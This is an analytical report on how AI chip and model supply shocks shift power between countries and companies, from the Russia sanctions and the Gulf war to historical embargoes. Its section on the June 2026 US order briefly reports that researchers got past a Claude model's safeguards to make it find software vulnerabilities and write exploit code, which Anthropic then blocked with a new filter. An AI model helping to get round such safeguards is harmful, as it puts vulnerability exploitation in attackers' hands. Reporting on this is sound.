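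Russia lost the most from the sanctions, while Nebius gained customers and Chinese developers gained users. The frontier was unaffected because Russia used so few of the world's chips. Even if a country bought 1% of all AI chips, redistributing its share to everyone else would advance the frontier by less than two days.

### How the Gulf war could have reached AI

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, nearly stopped soon after. Before the war, the strait carried about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas shipments, according to MarineLink's *Iran-Oman Talks on Hormuz Reopening Drive Down Oil Prices* (2026).

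In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It rated the risk as low for Asian chip plants and American data centres, medium for data centres elsewhere in Asia and in Europe, medium to high for data centres in the Gulf, and high for Gulf investment in AI.

Energy was the most obvious danger to chip plants. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30 to 40% of their electricity from gas, and gas prices in Asia and Europe had risen by about 70%. But TSMC spent only about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, roughly 3% of its revenue, and Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production. If governments rationed electricity, they would probably supply chip plants before other industrial customers.

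A much worse gas shortage could have become an asymmetric disruption that hurt the United States more than China. Mainland China gets only 3% of its electricity from gas, so Huawei's chip supplier SMIC would have kept its power while TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, lost some. American data centres were safe from the gas shortage itself. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't bid up American prices.

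The other danger was helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. A physicist told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon, one possible replacement, might cost 10,000 times as much. Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium. Taiwan was especially exposed because Qatar supplied nearly 88% of its rare gas imports, which include helium, in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

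Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other helium buyers. By one estimate it cites, the chip industry uses 24% of the world's helium, so the 70% of supply that remained without Qatar would cover chipmakers' needs nearly three times over if suppliers could deliver it to the right places.

### What happened to chip production

The disruption lasted long enough to test Epoch AI's forecast. Iran lifted its blockade in June but declared the strait closed again within days. *Oil crisis deepens* (Stephen N R, 2026) reported that traffic was down to four vessels a day in mid-September. More gas tankers from Qatar began to get through later that month. *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reported that Gulf shipping had largely recovered by December 2, although five tankers had just struck mines in two days.

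Helium became scarce, and prices doubled after attacks on Qatar's main gas complex in March, according to Manara Magazine (2026). Other producers made the shortage worse by protecting their own supply. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reported that Russia restricted helium exports in April. China temporarily banned them in July.

Chipmakers coped by using reserves and finding new suppliers. TSMC said in April that it had reserves and bought from several regions. South Korea expected its reserves to last through June. By July, the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). In November, a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. But one smaller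 American chipmaker, Polar Semiconductor, reported that a supplier had limited its deliveries.

From July to September, when the strait was mostly closed, TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion, up 41% in dollars from a year earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). Higher prices could account for some of that growth, but the number of AI chips rose too. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs, which TSMC makes, than in the previous quarter. Production might have grown faster without the war, but the forecast of a low risk to chip plants proved largely correct.

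### Gulf money and data centres

By April, Iran had hit Gulf data centres run by Amazon and Oracle, and it threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a large data centre under construction for OpenAI. The attacks disrupted some of Amazon's services. Epoch AI thought the larger harm would come from companies deciding that the region was too risky for new projects, but it doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres.

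The war also threatened the oil and gas income behind Gulf investment in AI. Epoch AI put this investment at tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI capital spending could soon exceed $1 trillion. If the Gulf withdrew $50 billion of that and nobody replaced it, the world would buy about 5% less new compute, which would delay the frontier by about eight days if the cut lasted. Total spending shows little sign of declining. In July, the four largest American spenders still planned to invest $635 billion to $665 billion in 2026, and bne IntelliNews reported that the total could rise to $725 billion.

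The Gulf states and the Asian countries that import their gas bore most of the economic damage, while American helium producers gained customers. The war probably did little to change the balance between the United States and China. Both countries kept making AI chips, and stable domestic gas prices also protected American developers.

### What these shocks imply for a leading AI power

Russia's experience is a poor guide to how far a chip embargo would set back China. Russia lost chips, workers, investors and foreign services at about the same time, while fighting a war, so we can't tell how much of its decline the chip ban caused. China also has leading models and a large chip industry of its own. But Russia could turn to a stronger AI power for open models, and China would have no equivalent source if American developers kept their best models closed.

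The Russian case is more informative about where lost capacity goes. People and companies that can leave may end up working for the other side, as Volozh and Nebius did. A friendly supplier may also have few chips to spare when its own customers are short of them. A larger country could face both problems, although China's large home market and greater computing power give its developers more reason to stay.

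Neither shock shows what would happen if the leader lost its chips. Frontier AI kept advancing because Russia was too small to affect it and the Gulf war never stopped AI chip production. Most of the world's helium supply remained, so Asian chipmakers could outbid other buyers and found new sources within months. Their success suggests that chipmakers could also replace lost supplies of other materials that have several producers. But American developers couldn't make up for a halt in Taiwan by outbidding other buyers, because replacing TSMC's plants would take years.

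## Which companies and third countries gain or lose

A supply shock can change which companies lead without changing the order of countries. Suppose chip factories make 100 units a year. They sell 70 to cloud companies under long contracts and 30 to whoever orders that quarter. A fire then cuts output to 80 units. If the factories honour their contracts, the cloud companies still receive 70 units, but the smaller buyers' supply falls by two thirds, from 30 units to 10. The cloud companies' share of output rises from 70% to 87.5%.

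Cash helps too, because a rich buyer can outbid others for the last available chips or pay in advance to reserve next year's supply. Designing its own chips protects a company from only some shocks. Google could keep filling data centres with its TPUs if Nvidia favoured other customers. But TSMC makes both companies' chips, so a halt in production in Taiwan would stop the supply of both.

### Concentration among cloud companies

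Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The extra eight percentage points amount to about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, almost as much compute as OpenAI had at the time.

The main supply shock of those years was the US ban on selling advanced chips to China. If the ban had cut Chinese owners' share of compute from 10% to 5%, and all other owners had gained in proportion to their existing shares, the five companies' share would have risen from 63% to 66.5%, less than half of the actual increase. The real effect was probably smaller, since China's share by location has stayed near 10% since the controls began in 2022.

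Ordinary investment probably explains most of the rise. The large cloud companies could pay for chips with profits from their older businesses. They also bought during a shortage. It came mainly from booming demand, but it favoured buyers with contracts and cash, just as a shortage caused by a fire would have.

Ownership is only a rough guide to who can use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and Microsoft rents some from smaller firms such as Nebius. A long rental contract protects a lab from a shortage, but once the contract expires, the lab must compete with many other customers for the same chips. Google is in a stronger position because it owns its chips and develops frontier models. In a long shortage, it could keep more chips for its own researchers while labs that rent paid more or grew more slowly.

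### The 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Most companies and governments use finished AI models over the internet rather than buying AI chips in bulk. A government can interrupt that supply too, as the United States did for the first time in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore disabled both models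 for everyone, including Americans.

The order went beyond earlier interpretations of export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had not treated remote access to cloud software as an export in three earlier opinions. The legal basis included a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is less legally novel because it restricts the sale of the chips themselves.

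Accounts of the government's motive differ. Anthropic attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do the same tasks when Anthropic tested them. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. The other is that the order continued a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude.

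On June 26, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for research. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

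The order did little direct damage to China, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models there. US allies lost more. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had access to Mythos before the order, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026).

### How governments abroad responded

Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, DW reported. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". He also tried to arrange European access through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that he promised more money for French AI in case that failed. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, but the US government could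 cut off OpenAI's models in the same way.

The European Commission had already proposed a remedy on June 3: tripling the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, as part of a €422 billion package that still lacks confirmed financing, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Even if capacity tripled in five years, it would grow only about 25% a year, while the world's AI compute has grown at least 2.5-fold a year. If the target refers to electrical power, chip efficiency would have to double every year for Europe to keep its share of that compute, unless Europe also devoted more of its data centres to AI.

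*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the order to American control of GPS. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. But a European AI model that matched today's frontier would be out of date within months, while a satellite system stays useful for many years. Woodward and Rogoyski think few countries can afford to keep up. They recommend that the others negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own hardware, pool computing power and keep open-weight models as a backup.

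### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

A developer or government can't withdraw an open-weight model from users who have already downloaded it. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the American order and advertised this advantage. Its shares rose more than 30% the following Monday. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) interprets this release, and an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a day later, as responses to the order. But training a large model takes longer than a day or two, so the order could have changed only the timing and marketing of these releases.

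Chinese models were spreading quickly before June. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, they had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024. By August 2026 they had more than 60%, and the American share had fallen from about 70% to 30% in a year, according to Fortune (2026). In mid-July, Chinese models processed 58% of the text that American firms sent through the platform, although those firms had regained access to Fable 5 two weeks earlier. Price is more likely than fear of another order to explain most of this growth. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while Fable 5 cost $50.

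OpenRouter's figures also overstate how far Chinese models have replaced American ones, because they leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that in July only 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Chinese models' low prices also make their share of revenue much smaller than their share of use. If Chinese models processed 60% of tokens at DeepSeek's price and American models processed 30% at Fable 5's price, the Chinese models would earn only 12% of the two groups' combined revenue.

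Open models limit how much an access ban can hurt. A country that lost every American model could fall back on Chinese ones, as Russian companies have, but it would still need chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that Beijing might stop the release of new models, for example if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. Existing copies would keep working, but they would fall further behind newer models every month.

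### Whom an access ban delays

An access ban may delay its intended targets less than other users. Commey models this with two groups, sophisticated adversaries and the many defenders who protect software. Each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a constant rate, λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to a group, releasing it immediately raises the group's expected capability at that time by

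q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After one year, adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, compared with 50% for defenders, so releasing an AI model that is equally useful to both helps defenders more. Commey proves that withholding the model gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

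The case against withholding depends on that difference in speed, but Commey's rates are illustrative assumptions. If adversaries' rate were 0.2 and defenders' 1.5, release would give adversaries 3.7 times as much added capability as defenders. Even when adversaries are faster, release isn't always better, because it also helps less skilled attackers and nobody can reverse it. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and permanent control was best in 18% of them. That share ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions, so it is weak evidence of how often control would be best in practice.

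The model also treats a group's routes to a substitute as independent, an assumption that would fail in a larger crisis. If Washington cut off access to American models and Beijing stopped publishing its own at about the same time, countries without a frontier developer would lose both main routes.

Whether the June order delayed adversaries depends on which capability it withheld. If Anthropic's tests are right, adversaries could already do everything in the Amazon report with other models, so blocking those tasks delayed only defenders. Adversaries had no such substitute for Mythos's strongest abilities. Even Kimi K3, which came out a month later, did not gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tests, while the most capable closed models succeeded in about 20. Withholding Mythos's strongest abilities could have delayed adversaries, but Anthropic found no sign that the bypass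 exposed those abilities.

### Host and supplier countries

Countries between the two AI powers either host data centres or contribute to the chip supply chain. A shock can strengthen or weaken their bargaining position, depending on what becomes scarce.

| Country | Gains bargaining power when | Loses bargaining power when |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Singapore | Chinese companies can't import chips but can rent them abroad | Washington restricts what their data centres may rent out |
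| Gulf states | American AI companies run short of electricity or money | War threatens their data centres and oil income |
| South Korea | Memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip | Taiwan stops making the dies that need the memory |
| Japan and the Netherlands | Washington needs their help to restrict chipmaking tools | China learns to make the tools itself |

South Korea's position can change fastest. If the world has enough dies for 100 chips but memory for only 80, the country's memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, can raise prices and choose their customers. If a blockade then cuts the supply of dies to 50, memory for 30 chips has no buyer, and whoever owns the remaining dies can bargain for a lower memory price.

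Controls on chipmaking tools reduce Japanese and Dutch companies' sales in China but give their governments influence over American policy. For example, Japanese lobbying kept the Chinese memory maker CXMT off the US Entity List. That influence could shrink quickly if Huawei's lithography machine works.

Host countries can improve their terms by dealing with both sides. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's Qwen while hosting data centres full of American chips. A host's threat to switch entirely to China is weak for now, because Huawei can't meet demand even at home. A host that lost its supply of Nvidia chips would still have Chinese models but would struggle to find new hardware to run them on. If Huawei began exporting chips in large numbers around 2030, Washington would have to offer hosts better terms.

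The United States has given its allies priority in some chip export rules but not in others. In January 2025, it issued a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access to AI chips and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands were among the 18, while Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states faced the limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. The June 2026 order initially made no exception for any ally. Britain's request for one failed, even though the country belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure chip supply chains.

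Japan and South Korea lost access to Mythos too, although American AI companies depend on their chipmaking tools and memory chips. Neither had a quick way to use that leverage, since withholding exports would have hurt its own companies. They could use it more effectively before the next crisis by asking for guaranteed access to American models in return for supporting controls on China. Britain and France have less to offer, because they supply fewer parts that American chipmakers can't replace.

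## Historical cases: what happened to those cut off

The disruptions of 2022 to 2026 are too recent to show whether a country that loses access to a rival's technology eventually learns to make it, but three older cases lasted long enough. French cotton spinners built a lasting industry in about a decade after war cut off much of their British competition. American chemists needed about 15 years to do the same after the First World War interrupted German supplies. Soviet computer makers, under a Western embargo from 1949, began one or two years behind and were seven or eight years behind by the 1970s. None of the three overtook the leader while the cut lasted.

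### French cotton under the Napoleonic blockade

In the mid-18th century, Britain and France each spun about 3 million pounds of cotton yarn a year. British inventors then built machines that could spin many threads at once, and by 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies and France had 900. Britain banned exports of the machines and the emigration of skilled workers. French spies and mill owners obtained designs and recruited British mechanics anyway, but French machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

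War began to disrupt British trade with northern Europe in 1803, and in 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the Continent. He wanted to weaken Britain, not to help French spinners. The blockade was weakest in the south, where the British navy controlled the Mediterranean and smugglers worked from Gibraltar and Malta. Goods for northern France had to take long, expensive detours, so northern spinners faced much less British competition than southern ones.

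Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this difference as a natural experiment. Juhász found the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative region) before and during the wars, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 land kilometres. Juhász then estimated

S_it = α_i + δ_t + γ ln(D_it) + ε_it

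where S_it is the number of mechanised spindles per thousand people in department i in year t, and D_it is the distance to London. The term α_i covers a department's permanent features, δ_t covers changes across the whole empire and ε_it is the error. A positive γ means that departments gained more spindles where the distance grew more.

Capacity in the French Empire rose from 380,000 spindles in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. The largest increases were along the English Channel, while many southern departments stagnated or shrank. Moving a department from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the rise in distance added about as many spindles per person as the average department had in 1812. Juhász found no such pattern in wool spinning or leather tanning, which makes other wartime upheavals an unlikely explanation. But the method compares regions, so it doesn't measure the gain for France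 as a whole. Some northern mills may have replaced southern ones that went bankrupt.

The protected regions kept their early advantage after the blockade ended. For each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of protection, it had two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The whole French industry grew at about the same pace. The protected regions also had higher industrial output per person in 1860, but this wider benefit had disappeared by 1896. The published version, Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), also found no wider benefit after the second half of the century.

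France caught up only partly. It had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and was a net exporter by the end of the blockade, although smuggling makes the wartime import figures unreliable. By 1828, cotton goods made up 7.5% of French exports, and French cotton exports had grown relative to Britain's. But tariffs still protected French spinners at home after 1815, so their survival in that market doesn't prove they could match British prices.

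French weavers had to pay more for yarn while French spinners improved. In Eure, a northern department, machine-spun yarn cost two to three times the pre-blockade London price, partly because raw cotton had become more expensive. Chinese AI developers are in the weavers' position today, because they have to use scarcer and weaker chips while Huawei improves.

### German dyes and American chemists

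German firms received 70% of the US patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. The First World War then suspended German competition. In 1917 Congress allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents that contributed to the war effort. In November 1918, a week before the armistice, it authorised the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. American firms later licensed 727 of the confiscated chemical patents, most of them between 1919 and 1922.

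In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) tested whether the licences helped Americans invent. They sorted about 129,000 US patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields, of which 336 contained at least one licensed patent. Tariffs and better scientific training could help American chemists in every field, but the licences directly affected only those 336. After 1918, allowing for earlier differences, American inventors produced about 0.15 more patents a year in a licensed field than in other fields, an increase of nearly 25% over the average of 0.62. French inventors couldn't use the licences, and their patenting showed no such effect.

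The comparison measures what access to German patents added, but it can't measure how much the loss of German products helped, because the war and the tariffs affected the other fields too.

American inventors took years to benefit. The increase in patents granted became statistically clear in 1927 and reached its full size only in the early 1930s, eight to nine years after most of the licensing. Patents and machines were of little use without people who knew the process. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American machinery and patents but couldn't work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the US authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors. BASF had left details of the catalysts out of its patent for making ammonia, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process.

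German inventors soon returned to patenting in the US. In the licensed fields, they received 103 US patents in 1911, two in 1919 and 103 again in 1930. But their share fell from 67% in 1911 to 37% in 1930, which implies that everyone else's patents in these fields more than tripled, from about 50 to about 175. By this measure, German dominance had ended by 1930, though German firms remained strong competitors. Patent counts don't show when American dyes and drugs became as good as German ones.

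German chemistry also kept advancing while the Americans tried to catch up. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany, so losing control of old patents doesn't seem to have discouraged German chemists from making new discoveries.

### Soviet computers under CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members agreed on lists of technologies, including computers, that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom lasted until 1994.

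Soviet engineers were close to the frontier when the embargo began. They had a stored-program computer running in 1951, a year after the first American ones, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). Over the next decade, American companies discovered a huge market for computers to handle business records, while Soviet officials still saw computers mainly as tools for scientists and engineers. IBM built over 14,000 of its 1400-series machines between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 of their important M-20 and M-220 models in about 15 years.

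By the 1960s, Soviet planners wanted a family of computers whose small and large models could run the same programs. Their own attempt, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program, and factories probably made no more than 1,000. IBM had made more than 35,000 System/360 computers by 1970. In 1967 the Soviet leadership included imports of foreign computers in its plan to increase production. Cappiello recounts this choice, which the historian Anne Fitzpatrick calls the "Make-or-Take" decision. The Soviet Union and its allies then modelled their new Ryad computers on the System/360.

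The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM computers had locally made circuits but used IBM's instructions and data formats, so they could run software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars. Copying also seemed less risky than creating another new Soviet design. Even so, the project took as long as IBM had taken to develop the original.

A follower that can't start copying a computer until it goes on sale will always be behind. If each copy takes seven years, the follower will be seven years late every time, even after decades of steady work. The Ryad series followed this pattern, with its first and second generations arriving seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985).

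| Technology | First in the West | Soviet counterpart | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | 1949 in Britain, 1950 in the US | 1951 | 1–2 years |
| Large transistor computer | 1958 | 1964 (M-220) | About 6 years |
| Medium-sized computer with integrated circuits | 1965 | 1972–73 | About 7 years |
| Supercomputer | 1976 | 1985 at the earliest | At least 9 years |

The microprocessor lag was shorter, at four to six years in 1984. But these dates record only the first delivery of each product. The CIA estimated that counting quality, quantity and cost would add about four years to the mainframe lag, and it expected the overall gap to widen through the 1980s.

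### Embargo or planning?

Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was probably an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. That figure is for the whole lead, so the controls' contribution could have been much smaller, and Mountain was assessing a policy he had helped to run. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, cite both men but argue that Soviet economic inefficiency may have mattered most.

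Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, put most of the blame for the gap on the Soviet system. They point out that the gap didn't close after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the relaxation was partial and Washington tightened the controls again about ten years later. Catching up can be slow even in a market economy, as American chemists had needed most of a decade to make full use of German patents.

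Some of the technology that did reach the Soviet Union was barely used. In 1976, Japanese suppliers handed over a complete memory factory in Yerevan that could make 120 million bits a year. It made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity for that period, because Soviet metals were too poor. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from the American diplomats' association AFSA, describes a 1975 survey which found that many of the 4,000 photocopiers Xerox had sold to the Soviet Union were unused, while 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand.

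Soviet organisations also competed with each other for the same machines. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, report that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. Moscow also cut itself off in ways CoCom didn't require. Goodman says travel restrictions kept Soviet specialists from meeting foreign colleagues, and argues that the Soviet military could have had better computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them.

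Planning therefore probably explains more of the gap than the embargo does. The CIA gave nine reasons for the Soviet lag, from production quotas to poor customer service, and CoCom was not among them. But the agency thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan could temporarily narrow particular gaps. The embargo withheld some of the help that a badly organised industry needed most, even if that industry would have wasted much of it. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". That is fair if "worked" means that the West stayed ahead, but the West's lead doesn't establish that CoCom was the reason for it.

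### What separated the outcomes, and where China fits

Three cases are too few to estimate odds from, and historians may have studied them because the results were striking. But the cases differ in ways that help explain the outcomes.

| Condition | French cotton | American chemicals | Soviet computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Imperial market, then a home market behind tariffs | Large home market behind tariffs | Planners assigned most customers |
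| Skill at the start | Some mechanised mills in many regions | Weak in organic synthesis | Close to the frontier |
| Access to tools | Cheap machines that French workshops could build | German patents and some German machines | Copied designs, smuggled computers and a few imported factories |
| Speed of the frontier | Fast; the price of fine British yarn fell tenfold in about ten years | German invention increased | Very fast; new generations every few years |
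| Length of the cut | About ten years | Up to seven years | 45 years |

China's chip market looks more like the French cotton market than like Soviet computing. The US chip ban gives Huawei a protected market, just as the blockade gave one to French spinners. Large sales help a factory improve, because high output quickly reveals which steps cause defects. The CIA suspected that Soviet factories made between a thousandth and a hundredth as many microprocessors as the non-Communist world in 1983, whereas Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia. But the French comparison fails on price. Northern French spinners could sell expensive yarn because their customers had few alternatives, while Chinese developers can still rent or smuggle Nvidia chips.

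Juhász has warned against using the French case to justify protection today, because such arguments work only for countries behind the frontier and because companies now move technology and people across borders much more easily (American Economic Association, 2017). China's chipmakers are behind the frontier, and the US controls restrict some of that movement, so the warning applies less to them than to most modern industries.

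China is in a better position on skill than the Soviet Union was. Lind and Mastanduno find that Chinese firms are absorbing foreign technology and innovating with it. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese firms affected by the 2007 US export rule increased their patenting on unrelated topics by about 42%, so they did more than look for substitutes. Chinese chipmakers have also recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, which could help them avoid Winthrop's problem of owning machines that nobody could run. Levin and colleagues are less confident because they see organisational problems in China like those that held back Soviet industry. The idle data centres reported in 2025 support this view, but DeepSeek's efficient use of limited hardware suggests such waste is not universal.

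The comparison with France is weakest on tools. An early spinning jenny cost about seven times a spinner's weekly wage, and most of the increase in French capacity came from new firms, at least in the first years of the war. Britain's ban on exporting the machines slowed France but couldn't stop French workshops from building them. An advanced lithography machine costs about $200 million and is far harder to copy, so controls on chipmaking tools keep Huawei's suppliers from taking full advantage of its protected market.

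China's position is closer to the Soviet one in that the frontier is moving quickly. Huawei's planned four-year lag behind Nvidia's B200 is about half as long as that of the Ryad computers, but Nvidia's output is still growing quickly. Unlike the Ryad engineers, Huawei designs its own chips, so it doesn't have to wait for Nvidia's next product before starting work.

The length of a cutoff doesn't predict the result by itself. The Soviet Union faced by far the longest cutoff and fell furthest behind, while French and American producers had a few years without much foreign competition, followed by tariffs. Time did matter for learning. If Chinese chipmakers need as long after the October 2022 controls as American chemists did after the licensing of German patents, their strongest results would come in about 2031. That date is only a rough guide, because the chemists had legal access to the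 patents, while China's chipmakers face controls that Washington keeps revising. Lind and Mastanduno expect those controls to weaken as the list of banned goods grows and allies tire of enforcing it, which would make the date earlier.

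## Historical cases: what happened to suppliers and bystanders

A country that withholds goods risks losing sales, because its customers look for other suppliers. American satellite makers lost market share after stricter export rules took effect in 1999, but later regained it. China continued to dominate rare-earth refining after cutting exports in 2010, while Japanese producers of hydrogen fluoride lost most of their Korean sales after 2019. A 1986 export deal brought Japanese memory-chip makers unusually high profits, but also helped the Korean companies that later overtook them.

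### American satellites under arms-export rules

In 1996, the United States moved commercial satellites from its arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the lighter rules for civilian goods with military uses. The same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China find the causes of this failure and an earlier one, which raised fears that they had also helped China's missile programme. Congress passed a law in 1998 that returned satellites to ITAR.

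American companies soon lost orders. They had won 75% of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites from 1995 to 1999, but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000, according to Mowry (2000) in *Common Ground*. For all of 2000, Flight International reported 13 American orders and 16 European ones, an American share of about 45%. The numbers are so small that American companies would have been back at 75% if they had won nine of the European orders.

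The French company Alcatel gained the most. Its market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. In 2002 it began to market "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no parts covered by the American arms rules, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) reported that the European and French space agencies paid part of the development cost.

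The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* blamed the law for encouraging foreign rivals' gains. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, considers the damage overstated. American companies' share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, but reached 69% in 2013, when the arms rules still applied. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order, so much of the 1996–98 revenue came from satellites ordered under the earlier arms rules. Hoffner also points to the telecoms crash of the early 2000s and Europe's own reasons for building a space industry.

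The delay between order and launch also supports the opposite case, because customers probably ordered most of the satellites launched in 2002–05 after the rules had changed. A telecoms crash would lower the American share only if American makers' usual customers cut back more than other makers' customers did. The rules probably cost American companies some sales for several years without permanently displacing them. These figures don't measure whether the rules achieved their purpose of slowing China's missile or space programmes.

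Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) reported a 2011 finding by the State and Defense departments that the government could conditionally remove communications satellites from the arms list without threatening national security. The removal took effect in November 2014, but sales to China remained illegal. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped the main ITAR-free product by 2013. State Department investigators found that the product's most profitable version had always contained controlled American parts.

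### Rare earths after 2010

China mined 98% of the world's rare earths in 2009, so buyers had almost no other suppliers. In July 2010, China cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard boats in disputed waters. Japan detained the captain, and China reportedly stopped all rare-earth shipments to Japan. China imposed further export taxes and quotas in 2011.

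Prices rose tenfold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium, and stayed high for about five years, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada challenged China's quotas at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014. China dropped them the next year.

Foreign manufacturers responded by learning to use less. Alfaro and colleagues measured each industry's exposure to the shock as

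Sensitivity_s = Σ_e (tr_es × comp_e)

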